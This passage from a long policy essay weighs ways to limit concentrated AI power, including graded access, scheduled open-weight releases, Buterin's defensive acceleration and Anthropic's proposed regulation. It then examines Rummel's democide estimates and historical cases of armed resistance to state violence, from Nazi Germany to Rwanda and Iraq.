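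Graded access does not restrain the developer, which chooses who counts as a defender. In the strictest version, only the developer and governments keep the full model. Graded access can therefore reduce misuse by the public while doing little to prevent abuse by the holder, unless combined with other limits.

### Open-weight releases on a schedule

The leading American AI developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security threats, including Chinese firms stealing and copying their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that a company claiming this protection should have to give the public capable open-weight models to keep, releasing them on a predictable schedule after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

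Companies could keep their newest models closed. The models they published would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release and of little use to rivals trying to copy the companies' best work. The institute thinks such models exist but accepts that the range is narrow. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. An American release much older than that would attract few users, and a newer one might fail the evaluation.

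If models become dangerous faster than people can prepare for them, the range could disappear and the schedule would stop. The antitrust protection, the other half of the bargain, is also risky because it would let the largest developers cooperate more closely, which many advocates of open weights fear. A company that could do without the protection would not have to publish anything.

### Spreading defensive tools

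Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would put more effort into protecting everyone than into choosing trustworthy holders. He calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) traces it to an essay Buterin wrote in 2023. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes it as developing open protective technologies that secure systems without centralising them.

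EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports a recent version of this argument, from about December 1. Buterin criticised "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would take the lead in AI, push for a worldwide halt and share the gains later. He argued that several laboratories following this plan would see each other as threats and race. Fear of losing the lead would encourage secrecy and shrink the group each laboratory trusted. He wants to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage.

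Buterin's clearest example is software. In September he argued that AI able to prove difficult mathematical theorems could also prove that a program is secure, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. This would give defenders an advantage if people proved the security of entire programs and of the operating systems and hardware underneath. He acknowledged that a definition of "secure" can be more than a thousand lines long and still omit something important.

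A secure phone protects against police spyware as well as criminals, so this kind of defence limits both the holder and private attackers. It would be much less useful against a government that sent armed robots to someone's house.

Buterin accepts some restrictions. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he considers limits on uses much less harmful than limits on users. He fears a society in which nationality and credentials decide whether people are second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI. Graded access would be a step in that direction. But he supported Moonshot AI when it removed some material useful for cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which weakened the model for everyone.

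The precaution had a modest effect. In Moonshot's own test, reported in the Turkish article *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a version trained without it completed 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version completed 81%. Moonshot acknowledged that general improvements in coding carry over to cyber tasks even when cyber data is missing. Limiting uses is therefore hard when a forbidden use needs the same skills as a permitted one.

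Buterin has also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights between several jurisdictions, making it harder for one organisation to control them all. Presumably each participant could stop the model by withdrawing its part, which would help against a coup but would also let one government interrupt everyone's legitimate work.

In November he also backed slower growth in AI computing. Frances reports his argument that, with better algorithms, today's data centres will do within four years what larger ones could do in two. He thinks people would lose little from the delay and would gain time to "harden the world". How much they can harden it depends on the offence-defence balance, and two extra years might not be enough for some pathogens.

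### When the holder stops cooperating

Someone has to enforce each of these limits, and the holder may control that person. A president can appoint loyal regulators, and a chief executive can replace the security team. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the remedies it proposes on the way to seizing power.

It replies that a leader can't remove all of the limits alone. A president can't directly change the terms of service that a company has built into software on its own servers, and a chief executive can't dismiss the government bodies that oversee the company. Both limits work because somebody else controls them, so they would become much weaker if the government took over the company. This is an argument against merging AI development into one state project, even when the officials in charge are trustworthy.

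| Design | Does it need the holder's continued consent? |
|---|---|
| Rules a developer trains into its models | Yes, the developer can retrain them |
| Contract terms built into a company's software | The company's, but not the government customer's |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Yes if voluntary, not the developer's if the law requires them |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Yes, the government chooses its suppliers |
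| Power to block dangerous models | Not the company's, but the government must be willing to use it |
| Court-controlled off switch for weapons | No, if the army can't disconnect it |
| Graded access for defenders | Yes, the developer can change the list |
| Scheduled open-weight releases | Yes for the next model, no for those already published |
| Defensive tools people already have | No, although updates may depend on a supplier |

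Limits that need the holder's consent can still be useful. Leaders may not consider seizing power until they see a clear opportunity, and a rule that takes months to dismantle gives others time to notice. Forethought also thinks powerful people have a reason to agree to limits now, because none of them yet knows who will have the strongest AI and each would be in danger if a rival staged a coup.

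Forethought also wants the limits in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup, because a ruler who can replace soldiers with machines could have those machines built without the ability to refuse orders.

### Rules written by an interested party

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies his rules would regulate. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in late 2026. Long before then, critics had accused it of seeking favourable regulation. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would mainly hurt open models. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators.

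Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised a different problem after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that the regulator is a single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut others out. His complaint about officials is unfair to Amodei's work as a whole, because the June essay does propose limits on them. But those limits mostly concern weapons, surveillance and legal disputes, and only one clause, about favouritism, covers the regulator itself.

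An author who stands to gain from a rule can still be right about it, and each rule has to be judged by whom it helps. Testing only models above a computing threshold spares small developers. Rules that a company can satisfy only by keeping its weights closed would favour Anthropic over Moonshot AI, whatever their effect on safety. A ban on domestic autonomous weapons has no obvious benefit for Anthropic's sales and could make it lose government work. Forethought, which doesn't sell AI, had proposed similar limits on weapons more than a year earlier.

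Anthropic has also accepted some competitive risk. Freedom Bunker reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, although leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can end this voluntary delay whenever it chooses. A law would be harder to abandon, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside the company. The law firm Crowell & Moring is somewhat more hopeful about legislation in general. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers but considers their scope and timing uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

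## How many people states have killed, and what the count shows

People on every side of the dispute over access restrictions cite killings by governments. The most ambitious attempt to count them is R. J. Rummel's work on democide. Rummel (1994) estimated in *Death by Government* that governments murdered 169,198,000 people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. He later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million. Many scholars think his totals are too high, and some of the numbers behind them are very weak.

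### What Rummel counted

Rummel defined democide as the intentional killing of an unarmed or disarmed person by government agents carrying out official policy. He included prisoners worked to death in camps, people starved on purpose, and civilians killed by indiscriminate bombing of cities. He left out soldiers who died in combat, civilians who died in attacks on military targets, and executions for crimes such as murder.

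He also included killings by rebels and warlords who controlled territory, as the political scientist Barbara Harff pointed out in a 2017 assessment of his work. For example, he attributed more than 3 million deaths to Mao Zedong's Communists for the years before they took power in 1949. His total therefore covers killings by anyone who ruled over others, whether or not they were recognised as a state.

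In *20th Century Democide*, the first chapter of his book, Rummel says he gathered over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes or groups. He estimated a low, a middle and a high figure for each. The middle figures add up to 169 million deaths, and he thought the true number could conceivably be near 360 million.

He attributed 61.9 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 35.2 million to Communist China and 20.9 million to Nazi Germany. These three regimes account for 70% of the total, so an error about any one of them affects the total more than errors about dozens of smaller cases.

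### How the total grew by 88 million

Rummel's 1994 figure for China left out all deaths from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country in a few years. Rummel believed that local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and that Mao changed course once he learned people were starving. His definition of democide excludes deaths that a government causes by mistake.

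Rummel changed his mind after reading a biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. In *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (2005), he wrote that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and hadn't cared. He accepted the biographers' toll of 38 million, up from his earlier estimate of 27 million, and counted all of those deaths as murder.

Less than two weeks later he announced another increase. He had been studying the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ran as a private possession, and estimated that 10 million people had died there. He then added 50 million to his estimate for all European colonies, which had been 870,000. His older total, extended to 1999, was 174 million. The previous increase of 38 million and this one of 50 million brought it to 262 million.

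A third of that total depends on these two changes. The Chinese famine killed tens of millions of people, but whether it was democide depends on Mao's state of mind, and many China specialists have criticised how Chang and Halliday used their sources. The figure for the Congo is also uncertain. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), which made the number famous, describes a fall in population over about four decades, including deaths from epidemics and children who were never born.

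### A test case in Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia makes up less than 1% of Rummel's total, but it is a good case for checking his method because he published his calculations for it. In *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide*, Rummel estimated how many people Josip Broz Tito's Communist government had killed. He had separate estimates for murdered Croats, murdered "collaborators" and prisoners who died in camps, but many victims belonged to more than one group. He didn't know how many, so he assumed an overlap of 75% for his low figure, 50% for the middle and 25% for the high one. He also had to assume how many prisoners died each year.

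He arrived at a range of 585,000 to 2,130,000 deaths, and his 1994 book gives 1,072,000. The three overall totals he found in other people's work were all below this range. He thought two of them covered only part of the killing and the third had no stated basis.

The statistician Bogoljub Kočović and the demographer Vladimir Žerjavić used population figures to estimate that the war killed 1,014,000 and 1,027,000 Yugoslavs respectively, including soldiers. Rummel's estimates of the number of people murdered by all sides during the war, excluding battle deaths, range from 1,230,000 to 3,425,000. He had checked his totals against his own calculation of the population shortfall, but he measured it up to 1965 and included children who were never born, so even a very large number of murders would have fit within it.

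Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, argued that much of Rummel's evidence on Yugoslavia was hearsay from highly biased authors. One of them, Ivo Omrčanin, who had worked for the foreign ministry of Croatia's wartime fascist state, claimed that Serb royalist guerrillas killed 500,000 Croats. Rummel considered this figure improbable, and admitted that it troubled him and that he could find no other close to it. He still used it as his high estimate and set his best guess at a fifth of it.

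Rummel expected overestimates and underestimates to cancel out, and Dulić disputed this too. Suppose a government killed 100,000 people. An estimate can be at most 100,000 too low, but it can be too high by any amount. If three sources give 40,000, 100,000 and 1 million, their average is 380,000 and the midpoint of their range is 520,000. Adding more sources won't correct this upward bias if some of them have a reason to exaggerate.

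Rummel replied by objecting to Dulić's calculations and denying that the Yugoslav case had wider implications. Dulić answered in *A Reply to Rummel* that this avoided his main point, which was the quality of the sources. But he left open whether better sources would change the overall results very much.

### The Soviet figure

The Soviet total matters far more than the Yugoslav one. Rummel thought the Soviet labour camps alone had killed almost 40 million people. Soviet archives, which opened at about the time he was writing, record fewer than 2 million deaths in the camps under Stalin. Those records are incomplete, since guards released some prisoners who were about to die, but few historians think the missing deaths come anywhere near 38 million.

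The historian Timothy Snyder, in *Hitler vs. Stalin* (2011), estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million people, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Rummel's 61.9 million covers a longer period, from 1917 to 1987, and includes foreigners, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap.

Harff is more forgiving of Rummel than Dulić is. She thinks he nearly always chose numbers towards the high end, but that nobody can collect precise figures for mass killing around the world, since few killers keep honest records. She once put the deaths under Cambodia's Khmer Rouge at 1.9 to 3 million, then had to lower her own estimate after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. In her view, someone looking for patterns across many countries doesn't need exact totals.

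### Whether killing rises with power

Rummel cared most about the pattern he summed up as "absolute Power kills absolutely". He attributed nearly 138 million of the 169 million deaths he estimated to totalitarian governments and about 1% to democracies. The ranges between his low and high totals for totalitarian, authoritarian and democratic governments don't overlap, with totalitarian governments highest and democracies lowest.

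Rummel attributed this to power being shared among many groups. In a democracy, officials also belong to churches, parties, unions or professions that want different things. A plan to murder part of the population would need many officials to agree, and any one of them could tell a newspaper. When democracies did kill on a large scale, the victims were mostly foreigners and the public usually didn't know. For example, the British government told Parliament that its air force was attacking military targets in German cities, although its policy was to bomb workers' homes.

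Rummel's 2005 revision, which added 50 million colonial deaths, complicates this pattern because several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments at home. If such countries caused even half of those deaths, the democratic share of all democide would rise from about 1% to about 10%. Rummel could reply that colonial subjects had no vote and few newspapers, so their rulers had almost unchecked power over them. That would save his principle, but it would also mean that elections do not make a government safe for people who cannot vote in them.

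Harff objects that the relationship between power and mass killing is probabilistic. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when squads sent by its government to hunt down suspected members of a rebel party killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people. She calls power "a permissive condition", meaning that it allows mass killing but doesn't explain why a government would want to do it. She attributes the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia, to rulers who were trying to remake society to fit an ideology.

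A link between totalitarian rule and killing is also partly true by definition, since scholars tend to call a government totalitarian in part because it terrorises its people. A fairer test would classify governments by their elections, courts and press before looking at how many people they killed.

### Private killers and armed groups

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) counted about 458,000 intentional killings in 2021, or 5.8 for every 100,000 people. The count excludes deaths in armed conflict. No comparable worldwide count exists for most of the twentieth century. At the 2021 rate, about 14 million people would have died by homicide from 1900 to 1987, when the world population averaged roughly 2.7 billion.

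| Version of Rummel's total for 1900 to 1987 | Killed by governments | Multiple of 14 million homicides |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 169 million | 12 |
| Soviet figure cut to 15 million | 122 million | 9 |
| Every figure halved | 85 million | 6 |

Even if every one of Rummel's figures was double the true number and the homicide rate had been twice today's, governments would still have killed three times as many people as private murderers did. So the critics' corrections matter a great deal for the history of particular countries, but they don't change the finding that governments killed more people.

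Recent decades are very different. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counts deaths from "one-sided violence", in which a government or an organised armed group deliberately kills at least 25 civilians in a year. It recorded about 14,000 such deaths in 2024, roughly a thirtieth of the number of homicides in 2021.

Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman, in *One-Sided Violence Against Civilians in War* (2007), used the programme's figures for 1989 to 2004 to compare governments with rebels. They found that rebels were generally more violent, and that governments killed relatively few civilians except in a handful of years. The largest exception was 1994, when Rwanda's government organised the murder of roughly half a million people, mostly members of the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. This is more than all the other one-sided killings of those 16 years combined.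 Since 2004, non-state groups such as Islamic State have also been among the worst killers.

The Uppsala figures understate how many people governments kill, at least compared with Rummel's. They exclude prisoners whom officials kill in custody, civilians who starve in a siege, and civilians who die when an army attacks a nearby military target. Rummel would have counted many of these deaths.

But the main reason for the difference is that mass killing by states is rare and enormous. By Rummel's estimate, the Nazis killed 16.3 million people in genocides, which equals about 35 years of homicides at the 2021 level. Private murderers look like by far the greater danger if we count only the years since 1995, but the opposite is true for 1930 to 1960. The longer period is more relevant to the break-even example, in which the state kills ten million people in a very bad year.

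The Rwandan genocide is also hard to classify in a count that separates killings by governments from killings by private people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part. Most were ordinary civilians, and many used machetes and clubs. The government contributed orders, lists, radio broadcasts and soldiers, but it didn't need a tool that its citizens lacked.

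### What comes before a mass killing

If power only makes mass killing possible, other conditions must help explain when it happens. Harff's 2003 study, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. She looked for what distinguished the 35 in which the authorities or their rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide, her term for the mass murder of people because of their politics or social position.

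Six factors together gave the best answer:

- The political upheaval was severe.
- The country had a genocide or politicide in its past.
- The rulers held an exclusionary ideology, meaning one that treated some group as having no rightful place in society.
- The government was autocratic.
- The rulers came mainly from an ethnic minority.
- The country traded little with the rest of the world.

Among states that had the other risk factors and collapsed into conflict, autocracies were three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit genocide or politicide. Harff concluded that Rummel was "partially correct", since regime type mattered but was one factor among several.

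Her model classified 74% of the 126 cases correctly, only slightly better than the 72% someone would get by always guessing that no mass killing would follow. But that guess would miss all 35 cases where one did, and the model identified most of them. The study covers only countries already in crisis, so it provides little evidence about a stable democracy deciding who may own a new technology.

Other researchers have found similar conditions. According to Harff, Matthew Krain showed that mass killing often follows a sudden change of rulers, when the new ones set out to crush their opponents. Benjamin Valentino and two colleagues found it most likely in civil wars where a government faces a major armed challenge. This is a problem for the theory that armed resistance deters a government, since resistance strong enough to frighten rulers but too weak to stop them may be the most dangerous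 kind. Another possible explanation is that the cruellest governments provoke the most resistance.

The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries every year by their risk of a new mass killing. Its model uses more than 30 variables, including past mass killing, a large population and armed conflict, which all raise the estimated risk. About two thirds of new mass killings have begun in countries that were among its top 30 the year before. But only one or two begin in a typical year, so nearly all of the countries in the top 30 will not have a new one that year. Diplomats can use the known predictors to decide which countries to watch, but the predictors are much too weak to identify which government will kill.

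Most of these studies don't measure whether citizens had access to weapons, secure communications or any other tool, so they can't show whether access would have made a difference.

### Whether others would kill if they had the means

Governments may account for most of the deaths counted because the people who run them are worse than others, or because governments have armies, prisons and control over food. If the second explanation is right, private groups that acquired similar means might kill on a similar scale, which would be a reason to keep those means from them.

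Groups that became governments provide some evidence. In Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia, Tito's Partisans murdered about 100,000 people in roughly three years as guerrillas, then 500,000 more in the ten months after they were recognised as a government. If these numbers are even roughly right, the same organisation killed many times faster once it had more power. But Dulić distrusts these figures, and by then the Partisans were also winning a war and taking revenge on the losers.

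In a more recent example, Sudan's government built up a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces, which went to war against the regular army in 2023. When the force captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters killed thousands of civilians. They no longer worked for the government, but they still had the weapons and organisation it had given them.

Such cases suggest that what a group has the means to do matters at least as much as its official status. They support keeping an army's weapons away from militias. They are weaker evidence about tools such as encryption or satellite pictures, which don't let anyone control a city.

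### Killing in societies without a state

Another way to separate the effect of governments from the effect of their means is to look at people who had no government. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that stateless peoples fought often and lost a large share of their population. He calculated that twentieth-century wars would have killed about 2 billion people if the whole world had suffered losses at the same rate.

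The psychologist Steven Pinker built on this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The stateless societies in his sample lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 to war each year. His figure for the world in the twentieth century is about 60, including deaths from genocides and famines that governments caused. Using Rummel's highest total of 262 million murders, plus about 40 million battle deaths, would raise the modern figure to roughly 100, a fifth of Pinker's figure for stateless societies.

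Critics doubt that Pinker's societies are typical. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson, in *Pinker's List* (2013), reviewed the archaeological cases and concluded that they were an unusually violent selection. Some sites appeared twice, and several others had evidence of only one violent death. Anthropologists have also tended to study groups famous for fighting.

People from state societies caused some of the deaths. Among the Aché of Paraguay, one of Pinker's examples, the deaths recorded as warfare were killings by Paraguayan settlers and ranchers. Elsewhere, steel weapons and competition for trade may have made fighting worse before any anthropologist arrived. These killings are evidence about the expansion of states at least as much as about life without them.

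In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers. In more than half, one person killed one other person, usually for motives such as jealousy or revenge. This looks much more like homicide than war. Such killings can still produce very high death rates, since one death a year in a band of 50 people is an annual rate of 2,000 per 100,000.

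Pinker's figure would have to be about five times too high for stateless life to have been as safe as the twentieth century was by Rummel's estimate. The evidence is too patchy to rule this out, but the more violent cases at least show that people can kill each other at a terrible rate without a government. Having much the same spears and bows as everyone else didn't guarantee peace either. The comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if citizens of a modern country gained access to a powerful tool, because the country would still have police and courts.

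### From a death toll to a change in risk

Rummel's count helps estimate one number in the break-even example, the yearly chance that a state will kill ten million people. Four regimes on his list killed at least that many: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. Between 1900 and 1987 the world had an average of roughly 85 independent states, or about 7,500 years of government in total. Four cases in 7,500 is a yearly chance of about 0.05% per state, half of what the example assumed. With only four cases, the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower, and it would vary greatly between a settled democracy and a revolutionary dictatorship.

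But whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on how much it raises that chance, which a death toll doesn't measure. Nearly every government in Rummel's period kept tanks, bombers and artillery from the public, including the governments that murdered nobody, so those restrictions alone can't explain why some governments killed and others didn't. Isolating the effect of a restriction would require comparing governments with similar ideologies, institutions and wars but different rules on what people could own.

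Rummel proposed limiting power through elections, a free press and independent courts, not arming the public. His view is closer to Acemoglu and Robinson's than to Polsby and Kates's. Harff warns that this remedy can go wrong, since failed attempts to introduce democracy contributed to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi.

A government that already intends to kill a group has a reason to disarm it first. A restriction imposed shortly before a massacre may therefore have made the massacre possible, or it may only have been an early sign of what the government would have done anyway.

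## Whether armed populations have been safer from tyranny

American supporters of private gun ownership often cite Nazi Germany as a government that disarmed people before killing them. In the usual version, Hitler made Germans register their guns, used the lists to collect them, and then murdered people who could no longer fight back. David Kopel of the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, has written that without gun control Hitler could not have murdered 21 million people.

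### Germany's gun laws

German gun laws between the world wars fit badly with the claim that gun control made Nazi tyranny possible. The legal scholar Harcourt (2004), in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws*, found that these laws mostly grew looser over the period. In January 1919 the new republic ordered everyone to hand in their firearms, and anyone who kept one risked five years in prison. A 1928 law replaced the ban with permits, which the police could give only to people of "undoubted reliability". In March 1938 the Nazis relaxed the rules again for most Germans.

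| Rule | Law of 1928 | Law of March 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit needed to acquire | Any firearm, and ammunition | Handguns only |
| Minimum age | 20 | 18 |
| Length of a permit to carry | One year | Three years |
| People exempt from acquisition permits | Mainly officials, dealers and holders of carry permits | Also licensed hunters, more officials and many Nazi party officers |
| Jews | No special rule | No licence to manufacture guns |

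On November 11, 1938, just after the pogrom known as Kristallnacht, Germany's interior minister forbade Jews to own firearms, ammunition, truncheons or stabbing weapons. But police had begun disarming Jews by 1933, when the police chief of Breslau seized guns from them on the ground that they were not trustworthy. That same year Hermann Göring, who ran Prussia, told its regional governments to send him lists of people with firearms licences, according to The Washington Times (2013).

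Such records led the police to Alfred Flatow, a Jewish gymnast who had won gold medals for Germany at the 1896 Olympics. Halbrook (2009) tells his story in *Arms in the Hands of Jews Are a Danger to Public Safety*, using a file from Berlin's state archive. Flatow registered his guns in 1932, as a decree of the democratic government required. Berlin police arrested him for having them in October 1938 and turned him over to the Gestapo. He later died in a concentration camp. Halbrook reports elsewhere that during Kristallnacht, Nazi leaders ordered their forces to disarm all Jews and shoot any who resisted.

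Stephen Halbrook is a lawyer who argues gun-rights cases, and Harcourt warns that his commitments make it hard to trust him entirely. But the two hardly disagree about the sequence of events. Halbrook himself documents that the interior minister wanted looser rules for loyal Germans once the regime's enemies had no weapons. Halbrook and Harcourt disagree about what the events are an example of. Harcourt thinks it absurd to call the events either pro- or anti-gun control, and tentatively concludes that the Nazis wanted less gun control than their predecessors for people they trusted.

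Several Jewish, Christian and secular organisations cited Harcourt in a 2008 Supreme Court case about a handgun ban. They argued that a law disarming Jews proves only that discrimination is evil. Halbrook replied that in occupied Poland the Germans disarmed all Poles and Jews and left guns only to soldiers and police. But an occupier who disarms the occupied population is also discriminating, so the example is weak evidence about a democracy that applies one rule to everyone.

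His evidence about registration is harder to answer. The officials who recorded Flatow's guns in 1932 worked for a democracy and presumably meant him no harm. Six years later, a dictatorship used that record to learn where to look. A later government could use any list of people who hold a restricted tool in the same way, however mild the original rule.

### Whether guns would have saved the Jews of Europe

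Alex Kozinski, an American federal judge, wrote in 2003 that if a few hundred fighters could hold off the German army in the Warsaw Ghetto for almost a month, six million Jews with rifles "could not so easily have been herded into cattle cars".

The Warsaw ghetto's fighters did delay the deportations. When they fired on German troops in January 1943, the Germans broke off a deportation after four days and did not return in force for three months. The main uprising lasted from April 19 to May 16. By the German commander's count, which probably understates his losses, fewer than 20 of his men died, while his troops captured or killed about 56,000 Jews.

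No German gun law could have armed the six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered, though rifles for that many people might have made a difference. Only about 500,000 Jews lived in Germany in 1933, in a population of some 65 million, and fewer than 200,000 of the victims were German. Most of the victims were citizens of countries that the German army had conquered. The Polish army, with about a million men and some tanks and aircraft, had lasted five weeks against the Germans. Guns did help people who had somewhere to hide. In the forests of what is now Belarus, the armed group led by the Bielski brothers protected more than 1,200 Jews until the Soviet army arrived.

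Private force also helped the Nazis bring down German democracy and take power. By 1932 their paramilitary organisation, the SA, had about 400,000 members, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. SA men beat up and sometimes killed political opponents. In February 1933 Göring made tens of thousands of them and their allies auxiliary police and gave them guns. The people the SA hated most were too few and too isolated to form a private army of their own.

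### The Ottoman Armenians

Halbrook also quotes the California judge Janice Rogers Brown, who suspected that the Armenians of 1915 and the freed slaves of the American South would reject the idea of a disarmed society. The Armenian case fits her argument better than the German one.

In February 1915, the Ottoman government ordered its army to disarm Armenian soldiers. The army put them in labour battalions and later killed most of them. Officials also demanded weapons from Armenian civilians and tortured people who said they had none. Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador, wrote that some Armenians bought guns from Turkish neighbours to have something to surrender. The government then deported most of the Armenian population towards the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.

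Armenians fought back in a few places. In the city of Van, perhaps 1,500 men with only a few hundred rifles held the Armenian quarter for about four weeks against troops with artillery, until the Russian army reached them. On Musa Dagh, a mountain by the Mediterranean, villagers fought off several attacks and hung out a sheet with a red cross to attract passing ships. The French navy took more than 4,000 of them to safety. No outside force came to help the Armenians in Urfa, where Ottoman artillery, partly directed by a German officer, destroyed their quarter in October, and soldiers killed or deported the survivors.

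Supporters of private arms conclude that more guns would have produced more cases like Van and Musa Dagh, which may be true of villages near a coast or a front line. But most Armenians lived far from either, and the army had already taken their young men.

The Turkish government has long presented Van as a rebellion that made the deportations necessary. That explanation is weak, because Armenian soldiers had been disarmed before Van and the deportations emptied towns where nobody had fought. Still, a government that wants to destroy a minority can use a few armed members as its excuse, so a visible stock of weapons can hasten an attack on a small group as well as put one off.

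### Freed people in the American South

After the American Civil War, several Southern states tried to keep guns from former slaves. An 1865 Mississippi law barred Black people from keeping firearms without a county licence, unless they were serving as soldiers. White people needed no licence. Congress overrode these laws within a few years, and many Black men came to own guns or serve in state militias.

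Being armed did not protect Black Republicans in Colfax, Louisiana. Both parties claimed to have won the state election of 1872, and in the spring of 1873 Black Republicans, many with rifles or shotguns, occupied the Colfax courthouse to keep their local officials in office. On April 13 about 150 white men, many of them Confederate veterans, attacked with better rifles and a small cannon. They set the courthouse on fire and shot people who ran out or surrendered. Estimates of the Black dead range from about 60 to 150. Three white men died, at least one perhaps shot by his own side.

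Federal soldiers arrived about a week later. Prosecutors won only three convictions, and in 1876 the Supreme Court threw them out. It ruled, among other things, that the constitutional right to bear arms limited only the federal government, so the freedmen could not rely on it against a mob.

At Colfax and in South Carolina, what the federal government did mattered more than how many freedmen had guns. Advocates of gun rights read Colfax as a case in which people had too few guns and a court refused to protect their right to have them. But Black residents slightly outnumbered white ones in the parish, and the defenders were about as numerous as their attackers. The attackers had the cannon and more military experience, and could expect that no jury would punish them. In South Carolina two years earlier, the Ku Klux Klan had stopped most of its attacks after President Grant sent troops and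 had hundreds of its members arrested.

Private arms worked better against the Klan of the 1960s. Kopel, Moody and Nemerov (2008), in *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?*, point out that many civil rights workers kept guns for self-protection. They cite the father of Condoleezza Rice, the future secretary of state, who carried a shotgun on a neighbourhood patrol. In Bogalusa, Louisiana, an armed group called the Deacons for Defense guarded activists' homes in 1965. Klansmen who drove past to shoot at a house now risked return fire, which is the deterrence that Polsby and Kates describe. The Deacons also had federal help, which did not reach the men at Colfax in time. The Justice Department sued the Bogalusa Klan that summer, and a federal court ordered it to stop its attacks.

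### Rwanda

Few Tutsi civilians had guns when the Rwandan genocide began in April 1994. The army and the police did, and the government had been training militias and handing out weapons to men it trusted. These guns mattered even though killers also used machetes and clubs. Alison Des Forges, in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), described how soldiers and police used guns and grenades to break the resistance of large crowds in churches and schools, after which men with machetes killed the survivors.

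In 1994, tens of thousands of Tutsi on the hills of Bisesero, in western Rwanda, held out for weeks with stones and spears. They charged downhill to get so close to the militias that no one could shoot safely. In May the authorities brought in soldiers and militiamen from other regions, who killed most of the Tutsi there within days. About a thousand were still alive when French troops began protecting them at the end of June.

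Of the six cases, this one probably best supports the dispersal argument. Most of the attackers at Bisesero had no better weapons than the defenders, who might have kept them off the hills for much longer with a few hundred rifles. Rwanda also had no tanks or aircraft comparable to those of a large state.

The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army made up mostly of Tutsi exiles, stopped the genocide by defeating the government in July 1994. It had also been part of the danger, because its invasion from Uganda in 1990 gave extremists a reason to call every Tutsi an enemy agent. Robert Gersony, a consultant to the United Nations, estimated that its soldiers killed 25,000 to 45,000 civilians in 1994. If private guns had been common in Rwanda before the genocide, the men who joined the militias would have owned many of them, and Hutu outnumbered Tutsi by about six to one.

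### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

Iraq is the usual counterexample to the claim that tyrants cannot rule an armed people. Saddam Hussein was president for 24 years, even though guns were common in Iraqi homes and shops sold them openly. Reporters in Baghdad just before the American invasion of 2003 found customers stocking up on guns.

In March 1991, after Saddam Hussein's defeat in the Gulf War, rebels took control of most of the cities in 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces. Many were soldiers who had kept their army weapons, so the rebels had more than privately owned rifles. Saddam's Republican Guard retook the south within weeks, using tanks, artillery and helicopter gunships that the American ceasefire terms allowed it to fly. Its soldiers killed tens of thousands of people.

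The Kurds in northern Iraq had been fighting the government for decades. In 1988 their guerrillas, the peshmerga, could not stop the army from killing 50,000 to 100,000 Kurds, according to Human Rights Watch, some with poison gas. In 1991 the army drove the Kurds back again, and more than a million people fled into the mountains. Then the United States, Britain and France sent troops to protect the refugees and banned Iraqi aircraft from the area. Saddam Hussein withdrew his forces from most of Kurdistan that autumn, and the Kurds governed themselves from then on.

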